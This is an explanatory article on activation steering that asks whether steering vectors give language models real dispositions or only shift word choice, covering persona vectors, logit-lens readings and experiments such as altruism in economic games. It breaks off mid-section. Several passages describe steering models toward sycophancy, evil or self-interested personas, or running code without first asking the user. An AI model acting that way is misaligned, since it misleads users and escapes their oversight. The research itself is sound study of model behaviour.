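# Does activation steering instill a disposition or only insert vocabulary?

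## What is activation steering, and what would count as a disposition?

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs. An experimenter adds a fixed vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal activations without changing its weights or prompt. For example, one vector makes the model bring every conversation back to weddings, while others make it flatter the user, give careless answers, or sound nervous. Researchers use steering both to control the traits a model displays and to study how the model represents them.

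Experimenters can easily show that such a vector changes the text, but it is harder to establish what kind of change it makes. The vector might produce something like a character trait, which would show in the model's choices and reasoning as well as in its prose. Or it might only make certain words more likely, so that the model talks more about caution but takes the same risks as before. To decide between these, we need to know how experimenters make and apply the vector, and we need a definition of a disposition strict enough that a steered model could fail to meet it.

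### How steering works

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the result to the vector. This running vector for each token is called the residual stream, and the numbers in it are activations. Activations are different from weights, which are set during training and determine what each layer computes. In GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, the residual stream holds 1,600 numbers per token. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability of coming next for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

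A vector added to the residual stream at an intermediate layer can affect the output in two ways. It can remain in the stream to the end and directly raise the probability of certain words. The later layers can also use it in their computations, as they would anything else in the stream. The direct effect is enough to change the model's vocabulary, but changing how the model weighs its options requires the later layers. An effect that passes through those layers may still change only vocabulary.

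In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built a steering vector from two words. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the residual stream at one layer, and subtracted the second record from the first. Then they gave the model the opening "I hate you because". It continued with an insult when unsteered, but with a declaration of love when they added the vector.

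Most later work replaces the two words with two collections of text, one showing a trait and one lacking it. The experimenter runs the model over both, records the activations *h* at a chosen layer, averages each collection and subtracts:

*v* = mean(*h*⁺) − mean(*h*⁻)

Here *h*⁺ stands for activations on text that shows the trait and *h*⁻ for activations on text that lacks it. While the model generates new text, the experimenter adds the result at the same layer:

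*h*′ = *h* + *a* · *v*

The number *a* is the steering strength. A positive value pushes toward the trait, a negative value pushes away from it, and zero leaves the model unchanged. Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers per token. If cautious texts average (3, 1) and reckless texts average (1, 1), then *v* is (2, 0), and steering at a strength of 1.5 adds (3, 0) to the stream.

Subtraction cancels whatever the two collections share, such as ordinary grammar, and keeps every difference between them, including unwanted ones. If the cautious texts use "careful" ten times as often as the reckless ones, some trace of that word will probably end up in *v*. The method itself therefore gives a reason to suspect that steering works through vocabulary, and the strength of that reason depends on which texts were used.

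The experimenter chooses the layer and the strength. Turner and colleagues tuned both and found the middle layers most effective. *Persona Matters* (2026), which studies steering in the writing and grading of short answers, used one layer at about half the model's depth for all seven of its traits. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) used layer 20 of the 28 in Qwen 2.5-7B because steering there gave stable effects. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) varied the strength from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5 for each of 53 traits, which shows how the effect on each trait changes with strength. Strengths from different papers are not directly comparable, because the size of the push also depends on the length of the vector. *Persona Non Grata* (2026), for example, rescales every vector to a length of one before applying it.

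### Persona vectors

Collecting texts by hand for every trait is slow. The persona-vector method automates the job, so that a description of the trait in words is the only thing a person has to supply. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the outline, and other papers supply the working details:

1. A strong language model receives a trait name and description, for example "sycophancy: excessive agreeableness and flattery". It writes pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions placed ahead of a conversation. One prompt in each pair calls for the trait and the other suppresses it. The same model writes questions likely to bring the trait out.
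2. The target model answers the questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. A judge, usually another language model, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. Many experimenters then discard the answers in which the prompt did not take.
4. The experimenter averages the activations over all the tokens of each remaining answer, averages again over answers, and subtracts one group from the other.
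5. The experimenter tries the vector at several layers and keeps the one that steers best.

*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used five pairs of prompts and forty questions per trait, with half the questions used to build the vector and half to test it. *Neural Transparency* (2025) generated 400 answers from a small Llama model, then kept only trait-eliciting prompts' answers that scored above 50 and suppressing prompts' answers that scored below 50. *Persona Vectors in Games* was stricter and kept a pair only if both answers passed.

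Feng and colleagues had a judge score steered answers to the held-out questions, and by that measure the method works, but better for some traits than others. The carelessness score rose from 2.8 without steering to 83.8 at a strength of 1 and 96.2 at a strength of 2. Self-interest rose only from 7.7 to 20.8 over the same range, which they attribute to safety training. Dependability started at 93.5, so it had little room to rise.

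These scores don't settle whether steering instills a disposition or only inserts vocabulary, because the judge reads only text. If it doesn't read closely, an answer that dwells on carelessness could score as well as a careless one. Step 5 makes this worse by selecting the layer at which the text reads most like the trait. The vector also comes from answers the model wrote when instructed to act out the trait, so it may capture the trait, the model's way of performing it on request, or the words those performances share.

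Other ways of building the vector change these odds but don't remove the problem. *Persona Non Grata* built 200 sentence pairs for each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) instead of using role-playing prompts. It matched each pair for length, topic and syntax, and recorded activations only at the last token. This matching keeps topic and sentence length out of the vector, but not the words that make one sentence sound conscientious and its partner careless, because those words are how the sentences differ.

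### The two other ways to produce a persona

People usually give a model a persona by asking for one. In Lambert's example, a user asks for an email summarizing a month's work and tells the model to write it as a burnt-out employee. This produces a prompted persona. The instruction sits in the model's input, where it can affect every later token, and the persona goes away when someone deletes the instruction.

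Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by continuing its training on examples of the desired character. The resulting persona needs no instruction or added vector, and it lasts until someone trains the model again. AI companies use this method, which they call character training, to give their assistants a default personality.

Neither prompting nor fine-tuning guarantees a trait that goes deeper than style. Lambert reproduces answers from several fine-tuned versions of a Llama model to a user who asks where to buy steroids. The sarcastic version jokes about the user becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the poetic version talks about rivers carving stone, but all of them refuse, as the original model does. On that question, at least, fine-tuning changed the style of the answer but not the decision to refuse. Steered personas should therefore be compared with real prompted and fine-tuned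 ones, not with an idealized character that no method produces.

### What a disposition is

A disposition is a tendency to act, reason and respond in a characteristic way across many different situations. Fragility is a simpler, textbook example. Calling a glass fragile means that it would break if something struck it, even if nothing ever does.

Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), treated character traits similarly, but added that a trait shows itself in endlessly different ways, while fragility shows itself in only a few similar ones. Ryle's vain man talks about himself, seeks out eminent people, rejects criticism, leaves conversations about the merits of others and daydreams about his own successes. None of these acts alone is his vanity. Ryle points out that Jane Austen had to show her heroine's actions, words, thoughts and feelings in "a thousand different situations" to convey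 the heroine's pride.

Ryle also gives examples of speech that doesn't match the speaker's reasoning or behavior. A parrot may squawk "Socrates is mortal" just after someone has stated the premises, but nobody calls the parrot logical. A skater may insist that the ice will bear his weight while he keeps to the edge of the pond and calls his children away from the middle. In steering, a lexical effect is a change in which words are likely that leaves the model's choices and reasoning as they were. Unlike the skater, who acts more cautiously than he talks, a model under a purely lexical "caution" vector would give more warnings but take the same risks as before.

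Ryle treated a disposition as a plain conditional, meaning that the thing would do *M* if *C* happened. Later philosophers found cases in which the conditional holds without the disposition, or the disposition without the conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes the main cases, all of which have counterparts in steering.

Packing material can mask a glass's fragility. The glass is still fragile, even though it would not break if struck. Safety training may mask a steered trait in the same way. The low self-interest scores in Feng and colleagues' experiment could mean that the vector carries little self-interest, or that it carries a lot and something downstream blocks it.

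The opposite case is an object that mimics a disposition it lacks. If a styrofoam dish is struck near a man who hates the sound of styrofoam, he will tear it apart, but that doesn't make the dish fragile. Similarly, a steering vector that happened to raise the probability of the word "no" would make a model turn down every gamble without making it cautious.

A dead electrical wire can be attached to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct if touched, even though it is dead. Feng and colleagues' system has a part that resembles this device. Before each reply, an extra pass through the model predicts which traits the situation calls for, and the program then adds the matching vectors at the matching strengths. If such a system behaves in character across many situations, that is partly due to the predictor, so a single fixed vector is a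 cleaner test of whether steering instills a disposition.

The philosophers Manley and Wasserman proposed one way to repair the conditional. On their account, a thing has the disposition if it would respond in the characteristic way in a suitable proportion of the relevant situations. This allows for exceptions and for dispositions that vary in strength. It also suits experiments, which can compare how often a model makes the cautious choice with and without the vector.

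Psychologists reached a similar view, but only after a dispute. *How Similar Are Students' Aggregated State Emotions to Their Self-Reported Trait Emotions?* traces it to the 1960s, when researchers failed to find substantial correlations between people's supposed traits and their behavior in the moment, and Walter Mischel dismissed stable traits for lack of evidence. Seymour Epstein answered that "the existence of traits is the demonstration of cross-situational stability", and that such broad tendencies still allow situations to matter a great deal. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* concludes that both sides were partly right, because traits predict long-run trends very well but single acts poorly.

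A person can have a trait without showing it all the time. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that only 18 to 33 percent of the variation in momentary Big Five states is between people, and the rest is within the same person from one moment to the next. An outgoing person is often quiet. So we shouldn't require a steered model to show a trait on every trial, or credit it with one because of a single striking transcript.

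Some readers will object that a vector in a computer is the wrong kind of thing to be a trait at all. On the account that Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, defends, the objection fails. To be extraverted is to match the stereotype of extraversion well enough: to enjoy parties, talk readily, take the lead in company and so on, other things being equal. What goes on underneath to produce the pattern does not enter into it. (Schwitzgebel's stereotypes also include feelings. The working definition here leaves those out, since no steering experiment could measure them.)

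On the same account, the presence in the residual stream of a direction that researchers have labeled "altruism" does not amount to altruism unless the model's conduct changes to match. Schwitzgebel gives a similar example about belief. He imagines a woman named Andi whose brain, according to a future scanner, contains the sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall". Andi would guess three feet if asked, and she would be surprised to hear otherwise. Schwitzgebel intends the case as a reason not to identify the belief with the stored sentence.

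### Six tests

If a disposition is a pattern across many kinds of response, a test of steering has to examine more than one kind. The literature on dispositions suggests six. The table uses caution as the example trait.

| Test | If the vector gives the model a disposition | If the effect is only lexical |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that need no trait word | The model takes the safer option more often, even when it answers with a single letter | Choices stay at the unsteered rate |
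| New situations | Caution appears in tasks unlike the texts behind the vector, in a form that fits each task | Words about caution appear whether or not they fit, and conduct stays the same |
| Reasoning | The model raises risks it would otherwise skip, and they change its conclusion | The same steps lead to the same conclusion in more cautious language |
| Self-description | The model's account of itself moves together with its choices | The account fills with trait words while choices stay put |
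| Contrary instructions | An order to be bold weakens the lean toward safety without abolishing it | Cautious words may survive the order, but choices show no lean toward safety |
| Persistence | The lean toward safety holds through a long conversation | The words recur through a long conversation, and choices never move |

The test of choices checks whether steering changes what a model chooses, which is better evidence of a disposition than what it says. It is also the easiest test to get wrong, because a vector that only favors one token can mimic a disposition and pass if the cautious option is always "no" or always "B". Experimenters can guard against this by swapping the labels and by rewording questions so that the cautious answer is sometimes "yes". They also need a random-direction control, which steers with a random vector of matched size, to show how much any disturbance of that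 size changes the model's choices. And they need to check coherence, meaning the fluency and relevance of the output, since a model too disrupted to process the question will also change its choices.

Epstein requires a disposition to transfer across situations. Transfer is stronger evidence when the trait appears in a situation very different from the one that produced the vector. Feng and colleagues kept half of their forty questions for testing, which is sound practice, but one language model wrote both halves to draw out the same trait. It would be much stronger evidence if a vector built from conversation also changed how a model handles money or reviews code.

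Ryle compares two boys who give the same correct answer to a multiplication problem, one by working it out and the other by rote while thinking about cricket. Their answers alone don't distinguish them, which is why reasoning is worth examining. Many current models write out their steps before they answer, so experimenters can read them. But experimenters still have to check that the steps produced the answer, because steering could add cautious-sounding sentences without changing the conclusion, and that would only be inserting vocabulary.

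Nearly every trait stereotype includes self-description, but self-description alone is weak evidence of a disposition. Ryle remarks that a man asked about his motives is likely to be less than frank, and that others do better to check whether his conduct matches what he tells them. The traits that models report also often differ from how they behave, which is why Feng and colleagues rewrote a standard personality questionnaire as a set of practical scenarios. Steering that only inserts vocabulary would put trait words into self-descriptions too, so the relevant evidence is whether the model's self-description and choices change together as steering strength increases.

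Contrary instructions test whether a trait persists under changed conditions, much as Ryle's marksman shows skill if he can hit the target again, or come near it, when the wind strengthens and the range changes. In steering, the experimenter adds the vector at every token, whatever the prompt contains, so trait words may keep appearing despite the instructions. Their persistence is not evidence of a disposition. Only choices that still favor the trait count as resistance. If the choices stop favoring it, the result is ambiguous, since the instruction may have masked a disposition that is still there.

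A steered trait could persist in two senses. It could last through a long conversation while the vector is on, or it could last after the experimenter switches the vector off. The second would be surprising, because steering doesn't change the weights, so only the text already written and any activations stored for it remain. Many philosophers hold that a thing's dispositions depend only on its intrinsic properties. On that view, any disposition steering creates belongs to the model and vector together, and its disappearance when the vector is switched off doesn't show that it was absent before. Ryle accepted that a disposition can be brief, and was willing to call a man indolent "during his entire half-holiday". But "instill" suggests something that stays behind, so the word poorly fits a tendency that lasts only while the vector sustains it.

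The six results may not agree. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, argues that people are often in between having a trait or belief and lacking it. He gives the example of Villia, who is scrupulously honest except about her dating life. A careful acquaintance, asked whether she is honest, would not answer yes or no but would describe where her honesty stops. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reject Schwitzgebel's account of belief and doubt that it handles in-between cases any better than other accounts. But their objection is about belief, which a rival theory explains in terms of stored representations. For traits like honesty and caution, the in-between description is hard to avoid, whatever one thinks about beliefs.

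A steered model could likewise gamble less without reasoning any differently, or show its trait in conversation but not when working on a spreadsheet. If it passes only on self-description, it has done what the skater does. It has a much better claim to the trait if it passes on choices, transfer and reasoning but describes itself wrongly. Ryle thought the vain man would be the last person to notice his own vanity, so a wrong self-description need not rule out the trait.

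## Does a steering vector simply make certain words more likely?

Some steering vectors do little more than make certain words more likely. Others change a model's behavior without favoring the words that usually go with it, because later layers compute something new from the vector. But we can't tell whether a vector gives the model a disposition from whether it acts directly on word probabilities or through later layers. Making a single word more likely can change how many math problems a model solves, and a vector that passes through twenty more layers may only replace one noun with another.

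### Two routes to the output

To get word probabilities from the final residual stream, a model first multiplies the stream by its output matrix, which has one row of numbers per token. This gives each token a score, called a logit. If no later layer reacts to a steering vector, the vector adds a fixed amount to each logit:

*z*′ = *z* + *a* · (*v* · *u*)

Here *z* is a word's logit without steering, *u* is the word's row in the output matrix, and *v* · *u* is large when the vector points the same way as that row. (Models also rescale the stream just before this step, so the actual push is somewhat larger or smaller.)

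A steering vector that directly raises a word's logit can look sensitive to context even though it adds the same amount everywhere. Suppose a vector adds 2 to the logit of "careful" and leaves every other word's logit unchanged. This multiplies the odds of "careful" by *e*², or about 7.4. A 1 percent chance of coming next becomes about 7 percent, and a 50 percent chance becomes 88 percent, but a one-in-a-million chance becomes only about seven in a million. The effect therefore shows up mainly where "careful" already fits.

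The word's probability also rises smoothly with steering strength. In this example, doubling the strength takes the 1 percent word to 36 percent, tripling it to 80 percent and quadrupling it to 97 percent. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a similar S-shaped rise for the probability of a steered concept. So a trait score that rises steadily with strength is not evidence against a purely lexical effect.

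The vector can also affect the output through the layers that come after it. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network called an MLP, which processes each token separately. Both work on the altered stream, and what they compute from it can depend on everything else in the prompt. A caution vector could therefore favor "no" after a reckless proposal and "yes" after a safe one, whereas a fixed addition to the logits of "yes" and "no" would favor the same word in both cases.

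Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, separated the two routes by experiment. They trained their vectors by rewarding a model for correct answers to math problems, instead of computing them from contrasting texts. A vector added at the last layer can only affect word probabilities directly, since no later layer processes it. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that vector mainly raised the probability of the word "To" at the start of the answer. When the researchers removed the vector and put "To" at the end of each prompt instead, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector.

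Steering one layer before the last worked better than steering at the last layer. When the researchers made this earlier vector bypass the last layer, it did about as well as the last-layer vector. When it bypassed only the attention part, it kept more than half its gain, so most of the extra gain came through the MLP.

Inserting "To", a word with almost no meaning, improved the model's math, presumably because an answer that begins "To find the area" goes on to work through the steps. Each word a model generates becomes part of its input, so changing one word can alter the reasoning that follows. A persona vector could work the same way. If it only made "Unfortunately" a more likely opening, the model would probably refuse more requests. Neither case would count as a lexical effect in the strict sense, which requires that choices and reasoning stay the same. Experimenters therefore still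 have to measure how a vector affects choices, even if they know how it works.

### Reading a vector as words

The usual test for the direct route is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The experimenter multiplies an internal vector by the output matrix, skipping the remaining layers, and lists the words with the highest scores. A steering vector whose list includes "careful" and "caution" directly makes those words more likely.

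Steering vectors for risk and safety often make certain words more likely. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) applied the lens to vectors extracted from models fine-tuned to behave riskily or safely. Many of the top ten words for the safe model expressed caution, in English and other languages. Vectors for the study's other tasks gave no readable list of words. Vocabulary is therefore an especially serious rival explanation for the effects of risk vectors, and researchers have tried removing surface-wording directions from these vectors to see what effects remain.

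The list of words can also change from layer to layer. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained vectors on math problems and found programming terms at layer 2, words about checking one's steps at layer 17, and connectives such as "because" and "therefore" at layer 30. However, a language model sorted the top fifty words at each layer into topics, and this method will find some pattern in most lists.

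The lens can mislead in both directions. *PatchLens* (2026) explains that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks high at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear among the top words. The method also assumes that the middle layers use the same coordinates as the output, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, calls its main limitation. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) addresses this with a "tuned" lens that first corrects for differences between layers. It studies function vectors, which make a model carry out a task and can steer it even where the lens does not decode the answer.

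Different tools may also give different readings of the same vector. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the logit lens showed a general "YES" in a trained vector, while a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into simpler components, mostly linked that vector to function words and delimiters. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found vectors that were unreadable through the lens until attention heads in later layers had transformed them. An unreadable list of tokens from the lens therefore doesn't rule out an effect on vocabulary, since the favored words may emerge in later layers.

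*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that the plain lens, despite its distortions, strongly predicts where steering works. In its framework, ordinary difference-of-means vectors fail where a model represents a concept but does not align it with the output words. This is some evidence for the lexical view. But a model might make a concept readable as words at the same layers where it makes the concept available for further computation. The lens would then predict success whether the vector acted directly on the output words or through that computation.

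### Raw embeddings and processed vectors

Turner and colleagues ran the earliest of these experiments in 2023, on GPT-2-XL. They had built a vector from the words "Anger" and "Calm" that made the model abusive when they added it at layer 20. The vector might have worked only because it still contained the two words' embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before any layer has processed it. In that case, the first twenty layers would have contributed nothing. To test this, they subtracted the embedding of "Calm" from that of "Anger" and added the result at layer 20.

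It had almost no effect. Given the opening "I think you're", the model continued with a mild accusation of lying, whereas the full vector had produced obscene insults. Activations from just before layer 2 had a larger but erratic effect. Some outputs were abusive, and others told the reader "you're a very nice person". Turner and colleagues concluded that the early layers compute much of the vector.

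The comparison wasn't quite fair. Activations grow as they pass through the model, so the raw embeddings gave a weaker push, and the researchers judged the anger by reading samples. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) later ran a better-matched comparison in *AutoLexSteer*, using Llama-3.1-8B and vectors meant to make the model use a particular noun. They scaled the embedding vector to the length of the processed one and added each at the same layer. A judge scored how well each vector moved sentences toward the noun, on a scale from 0 to 2. The embedding vector got 0.43 and the processed vector got 1.28. The embedding vector also did far more damage, raising perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a model, by 2.17, compared with 0.19 for the processed vector.

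So the 2023 result holds up, with one qualification. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input words and to score possible next words, so adding an embedding late in the model is close to a pure test of the direct route. Llama-3.1-8B uses separate matrices for these two steps, so its embedding only identifies the word.

Turner and colleagues also compared a wedding vector with putting the word "weddings" in front of every sentence. Both helped GPT-2-XL predict sentences about weddings. The vector cut perplexity by 12.5 percent and the word cut it by 11 percent. On unrelated sentences, the word raised perplexity by 13 percent while the vector hardly changed it. Steering therefore has a different effect from adding a word to the prompt. The vector could still be directly making wedding words more likely, because raising the logit of "bride" barely affects perplexity in a sentence where the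 model gives "bride" almost no probability. The tokens that gained the most probability were in fact mainly about weddings.

One of their examples hints that a steering vector does more than make certain words more likely. They steered the model with its activations on "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" minus those on "The Eiffel Tower is in France", and it wrote that the tower's visitors go to the Vatican, which neither sentence mentions. But "Vatican" may also lie close to "Rome" in the output matrix, and the researchers showed only the most compelling of three outputs.

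### A backtracking vector that does not favor "wait"

Stronger evidence for the indirect route came from reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. These models often backtrack, which means they stop, write "Wait", and try another approach. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for a vector that makes them backtrack more. They used a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B.

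The researchers took activations from 8 to 13 tokens before each backtracking sentence and subtracted the average activation over all the reasoning text. "Wait" had not yet appeared at those positions, so the vector reflects the word less than one taken from the word itself would. They built one version from the DeepSeek model's activations and another from those of the original Llama model run on the same text. Both made the DeepSeek model backtrack more, with the strongest effect around layer 10 of 32.

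They then multiplied the vectors from every layer by the output matrix and averaged the scores of all tokens containing "wait" or "but". The Llama-derived vector from layer 10, which steered effectively, did not favor those tokens. Vectors from later layers did, but were worse at steering. If the effect came from directly boosting "wait", the vectors that favored it most should have steered best.

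Neither version of the vector made the original Llama model backtrack. If the vector directly raised the probability of "Wait", it would have done so in both models, at least where the word was already plausible, so the difference must come largely from how the layers after the tenth process the vector. Ward and colleagues infer that fine-tuning taught the reasoning model to use a direction Llama already had for some other purpose. In the reasoning model, the vector also produced more backtracking than random noise or vectors for other kinds of reasoning step.

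The evidence comes from only one reasoning model, and the direction explains only part of that model's backtracking. The direction is active through much of the model's ordinary text, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Still, this is a clear case of a vector that raises a word's frequency without directly promoting the word.

### Steering that is lexical by design

Wang and colleagues designed AutoLexSteer to change which words a model uses. To make a vector that steers from "treasury" to "bank", they have a language model write pairs of clue lists, as for a guessing game. In each pair, one list points to "bank", such as "money, finance, teller, account", and the other points to "treasury", such as "money, finance, bonds, reserve". The vector is the average difference between the activations at the end of the two lists.

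Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B finished "The government moved public reserves to the" with "treasury for safekeeping". With the vector, it wrote "bank for safekeeping". With the raw-embedding vector, it also wrote "bank", but continued "of the river, away from the rising flood", so the word meant a riverbank instead of the intended financial institution.

The processed vector was also selective, as the judge gave it only 0.18 out of 2 on sentences about unrelated things. When Wang and colleagues averaged the vectors for five starting words, the averaged vector also worked on related words that weren't used to build it, scoring 0.59 on them and 0.23 on unrelated sentences.

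This vector only replaces one noun with another, even though its sensitivity to meaning and transfer to new cases might suggest something deeper than vocabulary. The researchers added it at layer 11 of 32, so most of the model's layers came after it. A vector can therefore act indirectly and still have only a lexical effect, just as directly making "To" more likely was compatible with better reasoning.

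The same method also changed what the model did. Wang and colleagues built vectors from clue lists for "refusal" and "honest" and had the judge score the answers. The refusal score rose from 0.46 to 1.66 out of 2 on harmful requests, and the honesty score rose from 0.39 to 1.54 when users made leading claims. On harmless prompts the scores stayed at or below 0.30, so the model had not started to refuse or contradict everyone. Refusing a request is an act as well as a way of talking, so a vector built from a word's associations can evidently change the behavior the word names. Wang and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the judge scored only text.

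*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes SWAI, a method that uses no steering vector and edits only the logits. SWAI starts from a table of how strongly each token is associated with, for example, polite requests as opposed to other requests. At every step, it takes the model's 100 most likely next tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 that score highest in the table. This multiplies their odds against the other 50 by about 4.5.

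With Llama-3.1-8B, a judge assigned 84.5 percent of SWAI's rewritten news articles to the intended one of three reading levels. With prompting, the figure was 37.1 percent, barely above chance. For politeness, the figures were 77.2 percent with SWAI and 56.7 percent with prompting. Prompting was a weak baseline because this version of Llama had not been trained to follow instructions. But human readers also recognized the intended levels, in 63 to 78 percent of cases depending on the level.

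The effect depended on which words the method made more likely. When An and colleagues shuffled the table's scores among the tokens, accuracy fell by 28 to 46 percentage points, depending on the reading level. Using the table for advanced text to write elementary text lowered accuracy from 91.7 to 9.5 percent.

SWAI gives a reason to distrust the trait scores that experimenters use to check persona vectors. A bias on words is enough to make a judge rate a text as polite, so a high politeness score for a steered model is no evidence of a polite disposition. The method would also be a useful control. An experimenter could tune a word bias until it matched a steering vector's trait score, then check whether the vector changed any choices that the bias did not.

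### The heads that carry a persona

Each attention layer has several heads, which work in parallel and each bring in their own information from earlier tokens. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) traced six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous ones, to a handful of these heads. They computed a persona vector at every layer. Its direction changed sharply after one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B), then stayed nearly constant to the end of the model. Within that layer, the same three heads, which they named style modulation heads, contributed most to every persona.

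When Qwen was prompted to adopt each persona, setting the strongest heads to zero, first in layer 20 and then in two other layers, sharply lowered its trait scores. Removing random heads had no such effect. Coherence and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, held steady. A prompted persona therefore seems to depend on some of the same parts of the model that steering acts on.

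Neither the exam nor the stable direction after the key layer shows that a persona changes only the model's style. The stable direction fits that reading, since it suggests that the later layers pass the persona along without much reworking, but a layer can use a signal without altering it. The exam tests what the model knows, which could stay the same while its choices changed.

Steering toward harmful personas through these heads sometimes lowered exam and instruction-following scores more than ordinary steering of the residual stream did, which doesn't fit the other results. Izawa and colleagues conclude that harmful responses are not just a matter of style. In two larger models, they found style modulation heads in several layers, so the localization to a single layer may not hold beyond small models.

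### Outcomes that are word counts

Some experiments measure the effect of steering by counting words. Turner and colleagues counted nine wedding-related words, including "bride" and "honeymoon". Counting words is a reasonable way to test whether a model talks about weddings, but less so for a trait or a way of thinking.

Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", and they checked this measure. Without steering, GPT-4o judged 63 percent of the sentences with a keyword to be backtracking. At the highest strength in the check, it judged only about 48 percent to be backtracking. By GPT-4o's judgments, then, strong steering increased the keywords faster than it increased the behavior. The researchers themselves, however, judged about 83 percent of the flagged sentences to be real backtracking.

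The difficulty is greater in Dadfar (2026), in *When Models Examine Themselves*, where the words are the main outcome. Dadfar asked models to make a thousand numbered observations of their own processing and to invent vocabulary for what they found. The outcome was the number of introspective words, such as "shimmer" and "pulse", per thousand characters. The steering vector came from activations on the word "glint" when a model was examining itself, minus activations on "glint" when it was describing light on a lake. Using the same word on both sides keeps that word out of the vector, though not the text around it. (Other researchers have extracted persona directions from wholly identical text.)

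In Llama-3.1-70B, steering raised the density of introspective words from 13.8 to 16.6. When the prompt described the model as mere pattern-matching with no inner life, steering raised it from 10.5 to 13.6. The choice of prompt made about twice as much difference as the vector did.

Dadfar's controls show that the effect is specific. Steering did not increase mechanical terms such as "statistical", and it put almost no introspective words into recipes or computer code. In a smaller Llama model, five random directions produced only detached analysis. But a vector that merely favored "shimmer" and "pulse" in passages about the self would pass all these controls. Dadfar also chose the layer where steering most increased the density of introspective words, so the procedure selected for vocabulary.

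Dadfar also tested whether the words were related to the model's internal state, which is more demanding than counting them. In unsteered runs, the number of "loop" words had a correlation of 0.44 with how well the size of the activations at one token predicted their size at the next. This correlation disappeared when the model wrote about roller coasters and knitting. However, Dadfar did not adjust the counts for text length, and "pull", a word the prompt supplied, correlated almost as strongly, at 0.40.

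Dadfar excluded nine looping runs from the main analysis because counting introspective words in repetitive text is tautological. Much the same objection applies to the remaining runs. If steering makes introspective words more likely, their count will rise whether or not the model has examined itself more closely.

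## Do steered models act differently or only talk differently?

Steered models do act differently. Depending on the vector, they give away more money, leave groceries unpacked, run code without asking the user first, or pick tasks they would normally turn down. But their choices often change less than their prose does, and sometimes change in the opposite direction. Even when the choices change as intended, the cause may be a different trait from the one the experimenter meant to steer.

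Whether steering changes behavior also depends on what the vector was built from. Altruism vectors change what models do with money, but Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* that vectors built from trait descriptions did not change a model's risk-taking.

### Altruism in economic games

Economists measure generosity with games in which people divide money. These games suit steering experiments because the outcome is an amount or a yes-or-no decision.

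In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang had Qwen 2.5-7B play six games and briefly justify each decision. They built an altruism vector from the model's answers to 50 moral dilemmas about topics like charitable giving and helping coworkers. In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 at a steering strength of 3. The vector also raised the model's offers in the Ultimatum Game, where the other player can reject the split and leave both with nothing, and made it cooperate more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

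In the Dictator Game, steering changed both how the model split the money and how it explained its choice, so the effect was not purely lexical. The word "kind" appeared 0.02 times per answer without steering and 1.1 times at a steering strength of 3.

Steering the model away from altruism made it talk much more like someone maximizing a payoff, but its choices did not shift to match. At a strength of −3, it used the word "utility" 1.5 times per answer, compared with 0.2 times without steering. Its choices became only slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2, and beyond that its offers in the Dictator and Ultimatum games went up again.

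Words and choices also diverged in the Apology Game, in which the model has previously cost the other player $100 and decides how much to pay back. As steering strength rose from 0 to 5, a judge model's altruism rating tripled, while the payment rose by only half. The $100 cap on payments weakens this comparison, since a model that started above $33 could not triple its payment. A strength of 5 is also high enough to damage the answers, and Sun and Zhang saw reasoning that didn't match the final choice at such extreme strengths.

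Their altruism results have two weaknesses. They don't report a random-direction control. And in all three games where they tracked dollars, more altruism meant a larger number, so a vector that merely favored larger numbers would also have looked altruistic. The increase in cooperation is evidence against that explanation, since cooperating doesn't mean choosing a larger number.

### Forgiving words and unforgiving choices

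Sun and Zhang built a second vector for forgiveness and tested it mostly in situations where the other player had done something wrong. In the Trust Game, for example, the model decides how much of $100 to invest with the other player. The investment triples, and the other player decides how much to return. The model is also told that this player returned nothing last time.

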